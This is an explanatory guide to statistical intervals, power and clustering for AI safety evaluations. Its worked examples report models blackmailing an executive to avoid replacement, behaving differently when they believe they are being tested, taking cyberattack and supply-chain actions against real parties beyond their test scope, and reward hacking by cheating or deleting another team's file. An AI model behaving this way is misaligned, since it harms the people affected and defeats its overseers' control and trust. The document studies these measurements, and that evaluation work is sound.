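The Wilson interval is a good default for reporting a measured rate. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even with small samples, while exact intervals were too wide. The Bayesian intervals were guaranteed to have the right coverage on average because they assumed the same uniform distribution from which the researchers drew the true rates. With other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the textbook formula.

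The exact interval is better when a tester needs a guarantee, for example to claim that a rate is below a safety limit. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average over different rates, but it can do so less often at a particular rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.17% and a tester makes 100 runs. There is a 16% chance of at least one occurrence, which puts the start of the Wilson interval at 0.18% or higher, above the true rate, so its coverage is 84%. The exact interval for a single occurrence starts at 0.03%, so it includes the true rate.

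A Jeffreys interval suits a tester who wants to state a probability about the rate itself. After zero occurrences in 100 runs, the tester can say that the rate has a 97.5% probability of being below 2.5%, given the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior matters most when occurrences are few. With the uniform prior that Bowyer and his co-authors used, this limit would be 3.6%.

With very few runs, every method gives a wide interval. In the earlier example of two testers who made five runs each, one saw no misbehavior and the other saw it once. Their Wilson intervals are 0% to 43% and 4% to 62%. Both contain the true rate of 10%, so the two results do not conflict.

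### When the behavior never occurs

After zero occurrences in n runs, a tester usually wants only an upper bound. The 95% bound is the rate at which n runs without an occurrence would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 100 runs, the rule gives 3%, and the precise value is 2.95%. The exact interval in the table ends higher, at 3.6%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule is too rough for very small samples. For five runs, it gives 60%, while the precise bound is 45%.

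Halving the upper bound takes twice as many runs. A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs with no occurrences.

### Blackmail rates for 16 models

Anthropic used 100 runs per model in its study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately harms the organization that deployed it. In the main scenario, the model manages email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that day with one that has opposing goals. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model tried to blackmail him. The Wilson intervals below come from those counts.

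| Model | Blackmail in 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 90% to 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 79% to 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 78% to 91% |
| Grok 3 Beta, GPT-4.1 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 70% to 86% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 57% to 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 55% to 74% |
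| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 41% to 61% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 9% to 23% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 5% to 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0% to 4% |

If two intervals do not overlap, as with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, the data separate the models. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models have the same rate, because both estimates would have to be wrong by a lot, in opposite directions, for the rates to be equal. The tester needs an interval for the difference itself. One method, which Robert Newcombe published in 1998, combines the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are p₁ and p₂, with limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, the difference p₁ − p₂ has the limits

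lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²].

The intervals for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.6 overlap between 90% and 92%, but the interval for their 9-point difference runs from about 1 to 17 points, so the data narrowly separate the two models. The 7-point difference between Sonnet 3.6 and GPT-4.1 has an interval from −3 to 17 points, so either model could have the higher rate. Bowyer and his co-authors note that Newcombe's method is missing from standard software libraries. They recommend a Bayesian alternative, in which the tester draws many random values from each model's updated distribution and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

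In some of these comparisons, a single run can change whether the interval excludes zero. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate is 13 points higher than GPT-4.5's, with an interval of 0.7 to 24.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed in one fewer run than GPT-4.1, and the interval for its difference from GPT-4.5 just includes zero, at −0.3 to 23.9 points. A one-run difference doesn't justify concluding that only one of the two models differs from GPT-4.5. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and if all the models had the same true rate, about six pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level.

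The results support a rough ranking. Claude Opus 4 and the two Gemini models blackmail most often, followed by the four models at around 80%, and then Claude Opus 3. All of these have much higher rates than GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3, whose order is uncertain. Llama 4 Maverick has the lowest rate.

The intervals cover only the sampling uncertainty from 100 runs of this scenario. Anthropic built the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail. The emails imply that employees have already tried to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board are out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors share his views. Anthropic also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. Opus 4's 96% is therefore a precise estimate of its blackmail rate in this scenario, but not an estimate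 of its rate in ordinary office work.

Small changes to the scenario shifted the rates by much more than the width of the intervals. A short addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%. Three prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, lowered Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. When Anthropic kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to 0%.

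Anthropic also ran control versions with neither a threat nor a conflict, and no model blackmailed anyone. In a related scenario where models could leak confidential documents, the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. Anthropic concludes that threats and conflicts caused the misbehavior in its main experiments, and the difference between 96% and 0% is far too large to be chance. But zero blackmail in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, which would be alarming in an agent that reads email all day.

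Dividing the runs into groups makes the intervals wider. In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 107 of 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real, and it blackmailed in 59 of those (55%). In 324 runs, it stated that it was in a test, and it blackmailed in 21 of those (6.5%). The intervals are 46% to 64% and 4% to 10%, so the difference is clear. The difference doesn't establish that the stated belief caused the behavior, because the model's own statements determined the groups, and its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

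### Rates near zero

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (March 2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues placed models in four realistic settings with opportunities to scheme, meaning to pursue goals such as self-preservation or acquiring resources against the wishes of the people in charge. They varied the model, its instructions and tools, the stakes and the amount of oversight.

Elstner reported baseline scheming rates close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. Adding instructions written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real commercial agents rarely did. These near-zero rates don't contradict Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% in Anthropic's scenario, because Anthropic designed its scenario to draw out the behavior, while Elstner measured a baseline.

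The interval around an observed rate that rounds to 3% narrows as the number of runs grows. It spans 0.5% to 15% for one occurrence in 33 runs, 1.0% to 8.5% for three in 100, and 2.1% to 4.3% for 30 in 1,000.

With 100 runs per model, observed scheming rates of 3% and 0% are not enough to show that two models differ. If both models have the same underlying rate and together scheme in three of their 200 runs, the chance that all three occurrences come from the same model is about 25%. Calling the model at 3% an exception would not be justified without a larger sample or more evidence, such as transcripts in which the model clearly plans to deceive someone.

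### How many runs a question needs

A tester may simply want to know whether a behavior ever occurs in a scenario. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, a tester needs 299 runs if its rate is 1% and 2,995 if its rate is 0.1%. That is usually enough to detect the behavior, but not to measure its rate precisely. At a rate of 1%, 299 runs contain about three occurrences on average. A tester who sees exactly three gets a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.9%, whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

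To measure a rate, the tester first has to choose an acceptable error relative to the rate's size. An error of one percentage point is small for a rate of 50% but makes an estimate of 0.1% useless. The relative standard error r is the standard error divided by p:

r = √[p(1 − p)/n] / p, so n = (1 − p) / (p · r²).

Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 20% takes 24,975 runs. That many runs contain about 25 occurrences on average, and if they contain exactly 25, the interval is about 0.07% to 0.15%. For any rare behavior, the precision depends almost entirely on the number of occurrences. A relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 occurrences, and one of 10% requires about 100.

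Comparing two models takes a further choice. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. With n runs per model, the standard error of the difference between rates p₁ and p₂ is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

The tester reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

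n = 2.80² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs per model. The table shows how quickly the numbers rise as the behavior becomes rarer.

| Rate | See it at least once (95% chance) | Measure it (20% relative standard error) | Tell it from twice the rate (80% power, runs per model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 225 | 197 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,475 | 2,316 |
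| 0.1% | 2,995 | 24,975 | 23,508 |

Telling 80% from 90% takes 197 runs per model, the same as telling 10% from 20%, because the binomial standard error is the same for 10% as for 90%, and for 20% as for 80%. With 100 runs per model, Anthropic had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Finding no significant difference between two models near the top of its table is therefore weak evidence that their rates are alike.

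These formulas assume that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester instead continues until the behavior first occurs and reports one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 1%, the reported rates will average about 4.7%, because the behavior sometimes occurs early by chance and produces a very high figure. Stopping rules can still save money if the analysis takes them into account. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool for this called optstop, which it describes as continuing where uncertainty is high and stopping where estimates are precise or stable enough.

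### Actions outside the scope of a test

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations outside the tests. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such cases in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had made 43 runs, was responsible for 17 cases. The other two came from a single run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made 35.

A scenario's rate should be the share of runs that contain the behavior, because cases within a run are not independent. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained at least one case, a rate of 21% with an interval from 11% to 35%. Dividing its 17 cases by 43 runs would instead give 40%. Sol showed the behavior in one of its 35 runs, which gives an interval from 0.5% to 15%. Both intervals are calculated as if the runs were repetitions of the same test.

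The institute then built a simulated evaluation of this behavior. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with Sol and GPT-5.5. Each model faced a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no run could cause real harm. The researchers also switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such actions.

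Astra reached the most serious stage of out-of-scope action in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and her co-authors give rounded figures of 29% and 6%. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, for 500 planned runs per model. No whole number of runs out of 500 rounds to 6.3%, so Sol's total number of runs was probably slightly different from 500. With about 500 runs each, the intervals are 25% to 33% for Astra and 4% to 9% for Sol.

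These intervals are too narrow, because five runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, all five would always have the same outcome, and each model would have only 100 independent results. The intervals would then be about 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 12% for Sol. Even these wider intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

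The evidence that Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 is weaker. Souly and colleagues report a rate of 0% for GPT-5.5 and conclude that the behavior became steadily more common over successive OpenAI models. But GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. If those scenarios produced 50 runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6% on its true rate, the same as Sol's measured rate.

A more explicit instruction greatly reduced the behavior. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced it in early testing, Astra acted out of scope in 26 of 50 runs (52%, interval 39% to 65%). After the researchers added an instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%, interval 3% to 19%). Because the researchers selected these scenarios for their high rates, the 52% doesn't represent the other ninety scenarios.

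The intervals also leave out errors that more runs would not fix. Some runs reached their limit before the model could get to the most serious stage, so the measured rates are lower bounds on what longer runs would show. Souly and her co-authors also believe Astra may have acted out of scope partly because it recognized the simulation.

Showing that a behavior can occur takes far fewer runs than estimating how often it occurs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious case from July in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work. Even when the summary included an explicit order not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. Those three runs are enough to show that the order does not always work, but the interval for its failure rate is wide, from 4% to 30%.

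In OpenAI's own simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 flags for Sol. If Sol attempted the same number of tasks and each flag came from a different task, the rates are 0.06% for Astra (interval 0.04% to 0.09%) and 0.13% for Sol (0.11% to 0.17%). Even rates this low can be told apart with enough runs, and this sample was more than twice the 23,508 in the table above. However, the tasks were all different, so these are average rates over OpenAI's tasks, not rates for any one scenario.

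In another test, OpenAI measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%, the opposite order from the institute's result. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Even with only 25 runs per model, the intervals would not overlap, running from 30% to 67% for 12 occurrences and from 0% to 13% for none. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, and a model can be safer than its predecessor in some situations and more dangerous in others.

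## Combining runs across many scenarios

A precise rate for one scenario can be a poor predictor of the rate in another. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra is asked to play chess as a test of its own ability while a strong chess program is available. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra used the program in none of five runs. Even with so few runs, the 95% intervals of 84% to 100% and 0% to 43% are far apart.

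Suppose a tester can do 1,000 runs. Using them all on one scenario measures the misbehavior rate there to within about three percentage points, but gives no information about any other scenario. Using one run in each of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios measures the average rate just as precisely, but gives almost no information about any single scenario. For example, a model that misbehaves 10% of the time in every scenario would misbehave in about 100 runs, and so would a model that always misbehaves in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest. Rerunning those 100 scenarios once would distinguish the two models, because the second would misbehave in all of them again and the first in only about ten.

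### Two averages with different uncertainties

An average rate can describe only the scenarios in the test, or a larger population that those scenarios represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They call performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

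A developer who reruns the same 50 scenarios on every new version of a model may need only the average rate over those 50, while a company that wants to know how an agent will behave in its offices needs the average over a population of office tasks. Both would usually use the mean of the observed scenario rates as their estimate. The company's interval around that mean has to be wider, because another 50 scenarios from the same population would have given a different mean.

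Testers usually write their scenarios, often with a particular failure in mind, rather than drawing them at random from a real population. Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of similar questions. The formulas then describe the uncertainty about scenarios that the same people might have written in the same way. If testers kept only the scenarios that produced the most misbehavior, no formula can turn the average across those scenarios into a rate for ordinary use.

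### Variance between and within scenarios

Suppose a tester draws m scenarios at random and runs each one K times. Scenario i has a true rate pᵢ, and the share of its runs that show the behavior is

kᵢ/K = pᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error from having only K runs. Chance enters in two places:

- The draw of the scenario determines pᵢ. Let V be the variance of the true rates across the population, or the variance *between* scenarios.
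- The K runs determine eᵢ, whose variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. Let W be the mean of p(1 − p) across the population, or the mean variance *within* scenarios.

The error eᵢ averages zero whatever the value of pᵢ, so the variances add up, and the observed share for one random scenario has variance V + W/K. The mean of m independent scenarios has a variance m times smaller:

variance of the average rate = (V + W/K) / m.

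Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only W/K. For an average over exactly these scenarios, sampling scenarios adds no variance, so V drops out and the variance is W/(mK), with W averaged over the set.

If μ is the average rate and each run scores 0 or 1, V and W add up to μ(1 − μ). With one run per scenario, the variance is therefore μ(1 − μ)/m, the ordinary binomial formula, whether the behavior is spread across many scenarios or confined to a few. The split between V and W affects the variance only when the tester repeats scenarios.

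### How much more runs can save

In Miller's example, scenario rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each scenario K times instead of once multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. This factor is above one third for any K, so extra runs always remove less than two thirds of the variance.

Unwanted behaviors rarely have such evenly spread rates. In many tests, most scenarios probably have rates near zero and a few have high rates. Suppose a tenth of scenarios have a rate of 80% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average is 8%, V is 0.0576 and W is 0.016, so more runs per scenario can remove at most 22% of the variance. If every scenario instead had a rate of 8%, V would be zero, and an extra run of an existing scenario would reduce the variance as much as a run of a new one. The table shows how much repeating each scenario reduces the variance.

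| Runs per scenario | Rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% | A tenth of scenarios at 80%, the rest at 0% | Every scenario at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 16% | 75% |
| 6 | 56% | 18% | 83% |
| No limit | 67% | 22% | 100% |

When a few scenarios account for most of the misbehavior, a small test may also miss them. If 2% of scenarios have high rates, a random set of 25 has a 60% chance of containing none. The measured rate would then be near zero, with a narrow interval, and more runs of the same 25 scenarios would narrow the interval further without correcting the estimate.

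Miller advises raising K until W/K is small compared with V, after which further runs have little effect. Cost matters too, because a realistic scenario may take days to write and a run a few minutes of computing. If a new scenario costs c times as much as a run, the most precise use of a fixed budget is about

K = √(c · W/V).

When c = 50, the best number of runs per scenario is ten for Miller's evenly spread rates and about four for the example in which a tenth of scenarios have a rate of 80%.

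A tester can remove W without repeated runs if the behavior depends on a single token, such as "yes" or "no", and the provider reveals token probabilities. The tester can then read the scenario rate directly from those probabilities. In Miller's example, this achieves the full two-thirds reduction in variance. The method doesn't work when the model reasons before answering or acts over many steps, which rules out most tests of agents.

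### The design effect

People often count all runs together and report, for example, 1,000 runs. How much information those runs hold about a population depends on how strongly runs of the same scenario resemble each other. The measure of this resemblance is the correlation r between two runs of the same scenario:

r = V / (V + W).

If every scenario has the same rate, r is 0. If each scenario always or never produces the behavior, r is 1. Substituting r into the variance formula gives

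variance = [μ(1 − μ) / (mK)] · [1 + (K − 1)r].

The first bracket is the variance that mK independent runs would give. The second is the *design effect*, the factor by which repeating scenarios inflates that variance. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the population.

With 10 scenarios of 100 runs each and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 1,000 runs therefore give about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the correct interval is about 5.5 times as wide as one calculated as if all 1,000 runs were independent.

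| Scenarios × runs | Design effect at r = 0.3 | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 100 × 10 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

More runs of the ten scenarios would barely help. As K grows, the equivalent number approaches m/r, which is 33.3 here.

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain test, with five runs per scenario, r = 0.3 would give a design effect of 2.2. The interval for GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% would be about 24% to 35%, which is wider than the earlier interval for fully independent runs and narrower than the one for fully identical runs.

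### Clustered standard errors

A tester doesn't need to know r in advance, because the observed results show how much runs of the same scenario resemble each other. A *clustered standard error* uses this information. For each cluster of related results, the tester adds up the deviations from the overall mean and squares the sum. With N results in total, the standard error is

√[sum of the squared cluster totals] / N.

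The method adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so a cluster whose runs deviate in the same direction adds more to the total than one whose deviations cancel out. When every scenario has the same number of runs, this is equivalent to treating each scenario's rate as a single data point, apart from a small-sample correction.

Suppose a model is run ten times in each of five scenarios and misbehaves in 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 of those runs. The overall rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Calculating it from the five scenario rates (0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 70%) gives 13.0 points, more than twice as large. With only five scenarios, the 95% interval also needs a multiplier of about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96, which makes it 20% plus or minus 36 points. Five scenarios are too few for any useful claim about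 a population.

Miller compared standard errors with and without clustering on real results from Anthropic models. The gap was largest on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he clustered them by passage. The variance was therefore about nine times as large with clustering, and the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

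The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 math problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on another reading test, RACE-H. MGSM's ratio implies an r of about 0.28. These clusters are related questions instead of repeated runs, but the arithmetic is the same. Safety tests can have both kinds of cluster when several scenarios share a fictional company or a set of tools. The tester should then cluster by group of related scenarios instead of by single scenario.

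### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

Variation between scenarios matters less when a tester compares two models on the same scenarios. In a *paired comparison*, the tester subtracts one model's rate from the other's in each scenario and computes the standard error from those differences. Scenarios that produce a high rate of the behavior in one model often do so in the other, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation.

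Suppose a second model misbehaves in 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 of ten runs in the same five scenarios. Its average is 32%, 12 points higher than the first model's. If the tester ignores the pairing, the difference has a standard error of 20.6 points and looks like noise. The five paired differences are 0, 10, 10, 20 and 20 points, and their mean has a standard error of 3.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 22 points.

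That interval assumes the differences are roughly normal, which we can't confirm from five scenarios. A *permutation test* avoids this assumption. If the two models behaved alike, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, so the test tries every combination of signs and counts how many produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here 4 of the 32 combinations do, which gives a p-value (the chance of an average difference at least this large if the models behaved alike) of 12.5%. With five scenarios, the p-value could not fall below 6.25% even if all the differences were in the same direction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that performs this test and computes intervals by resampling whole clusters.

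Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2C/m, where C is the covariance between the two models' scenario rates. Miller estimates that if the rates are evenly spread, have a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and are known exactly, pairing removes one third of the variance.

Even paired tests need many scenarios to detect small differences. Under the same assumptions, Miller finds that a test needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. With 198 questions, running each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, 25 scenarios with five runs each would reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more.

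A ranking involves many comparisons at once. Chandrahas reanalyzed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and used Holm's procedure to correct for comparing all 36 pairs. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 36, the next with 5% divided by 35, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction, though each would have passed a 5% test on its own. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so the models could not be compared question by question, and notes that such paired data could have separated more of the neighbors.

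### Hierarchical models

The methods so far use each scenario's results only to calculate that scenario's rate. A *hierarchical model* also assumes that the scenario rates follow a common distribution, and it estimates the distribution and the individual rates together. A simple version has four steps:

1. Each scenario has its own rate pᵢ, and the count of runs that show the behavior follows the binomial distribution.
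2. The model converts each rate to log-odds, ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)], which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
3. The log-odds follow a normal distribution across scenarios, with an unknown mean and spread.
4. The software finds the means, spreads and scenario rates that fit all the counts together. To get the average rate, it converts the whole distribution back into probabilities and averages them.

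Averaging the log-odds before converting them back to rates would give the wrong average rate. If the log-odds have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, the median scenario has a rate of about 5%, but the average rate is about 13%, because a few scenarios have much higher rates.

When several AI models are tested on the same scenarios, analysts can model the log-odds of the behavior as the sum of one number for the AI model and one for the scenario. Results from all the AI models then help estimate how strongly each scenario provokes the behavior. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model.

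Hierarchical models use *partial pooling*, which pulls extreme results toward the average, more strongly when a scenario has few runs. Suppose scenario rates follow the beta distribution Beta(1, 9), whose mean is 10%. A scenario with the behavior in 2 of 5 runs gets an estimate of (2 + 1)/(5 + 10) = 20% instead of 40%. With 40 of 100 runs, the estimate is 37%. Partial pooling keeps the tester from overreacting to a few lucky or unlucky runs, but it can also hide a real trigger. A scenario with the behavior in all five runs gets an estimate of only 40%, which is far too low if the true rate is 100%.

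Keller and colleagues tested such mixed models on simulated data and on results from 22 advanced language models on three benchmarks. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts the variation between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the same intervals are valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

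Mixed models can also separate V from W in real data. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with results on the logic problems, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more from problem to problem. A tester with a fixed budget would therefore learn more from adding new table problems than from repeating runs. The estimates of question difficulty were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

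The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. A typical mixed model assumes that log-odds are normally distributed across scenarios and that each scenario has the same effect on every AI model. Unwanted behavior may violate the first assumption if, for example, most scenarios never produce it and a few almost always do, and the second if each AI model has its own triggers. NIST says that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and these checks can reveal problems with the benchmark itself.

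*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian version. It adds priors for the overall mean and for the spread at each level. Runs can be grouped by scenario, scenarios by subject area, and subject areas by AI model. The software draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the data and priors, then reports the narrowest range containing 95% of them. The tester has to check that four separate chains of draws agree before trusting the result. The paper recommends the method especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 data points each.

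However, the hierarchical model changed the results little in its main published examples, which have plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated success rate was 47% on 1,257 coding problems, with an interval from 44% to 49%, and 84% on 6,768 reasoning problems, with an interval from 83% to 85%. The textbook formula gives nearly identical 95% intervals for both sets. Luettgau and colleagues point out that the plain standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals, but this is expected because a 95% interval extends almost two standard errors in each direction. When GPT-4o was compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hierarchical model and ordinary tests also both showed GPT-4o ahead on the same two sets, one of coding problems and one of reasoning problems.

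The two methods differ most clearly in the overall score. Pooling all the problems gives about 78%, because reasoning problems outnumber coding problems by more than five to one. The hierarchical model gives about 65%, midway between the rates for the two subject areas, because it counts them equally. A tester could make the same choice by averaging the two rates.

The priors matter much more when there is little data. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between areas puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about five percentage points for rates near 50%. The two areas were almost 1.8 apart on that scale, and it took thousands of problems to override the prior. With only a few runs in each of two scenarios, the same prior could pull the estimates for scenarios with observed rates of 0% and 100% almost together. A tester who expects some scenarios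 to trigger a behavior and others not to should choose a much wider prior and report how the results change under a different prior.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Two models can meet this criterion just because one was measured imprecisely. For example, a model that misbehaves in 1 of 5 runs has a Wilson interval from 4% to 62%, which contains the 8% to 12% interval of a model that misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs. The two would count as equivalent even though their true rates could be 50% and 10%.

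### What the Gray Swan tracker can rank

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without properly completing its task. Reward hacking rates for 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

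*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

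Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means its scenario rates add up to 20%. It could have cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Sol's rates add up to about 28%, so the difference between the two models could come from a few runs in a single scenario.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of similar width. The table shows Wilson intervals for other models, assuming their results are equally informative. These intervals are only a rough guide because r may differ between models.

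| Model | Reward-hacking rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 55% to 70% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 43% to 59% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 13% to 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 9% to 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.2% to 7.8% (reported) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3% to 4.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2% to 4.1% |

The design can separate the models into broad groups. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than the models at the low end, and no plausible correlation between runs could explain a 50-point gap. Claude Opus 5.5 probably also cheats less than Opus 5, but their ten-point gap might not remain statistically significant after correcting for comparisons between all 190 pairs of models.

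The exact order is much less certain. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, but the 3.3-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could be chance, and the 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol almost certainly could be too. At the other end of the ranking, the 12-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 is borderline significant before any correction. More runs could show which of the two cheats more on these 25 scenarios, but a claim about similar tasks in general needs more scenarios.

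Pairing results could make some of these comparisons more precise, since all the models face the same test. Faisal says that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders could compare two models environment by environment. However, if scenarios in the same environment produce similar results, the test has closer to 11 independent units than 25.

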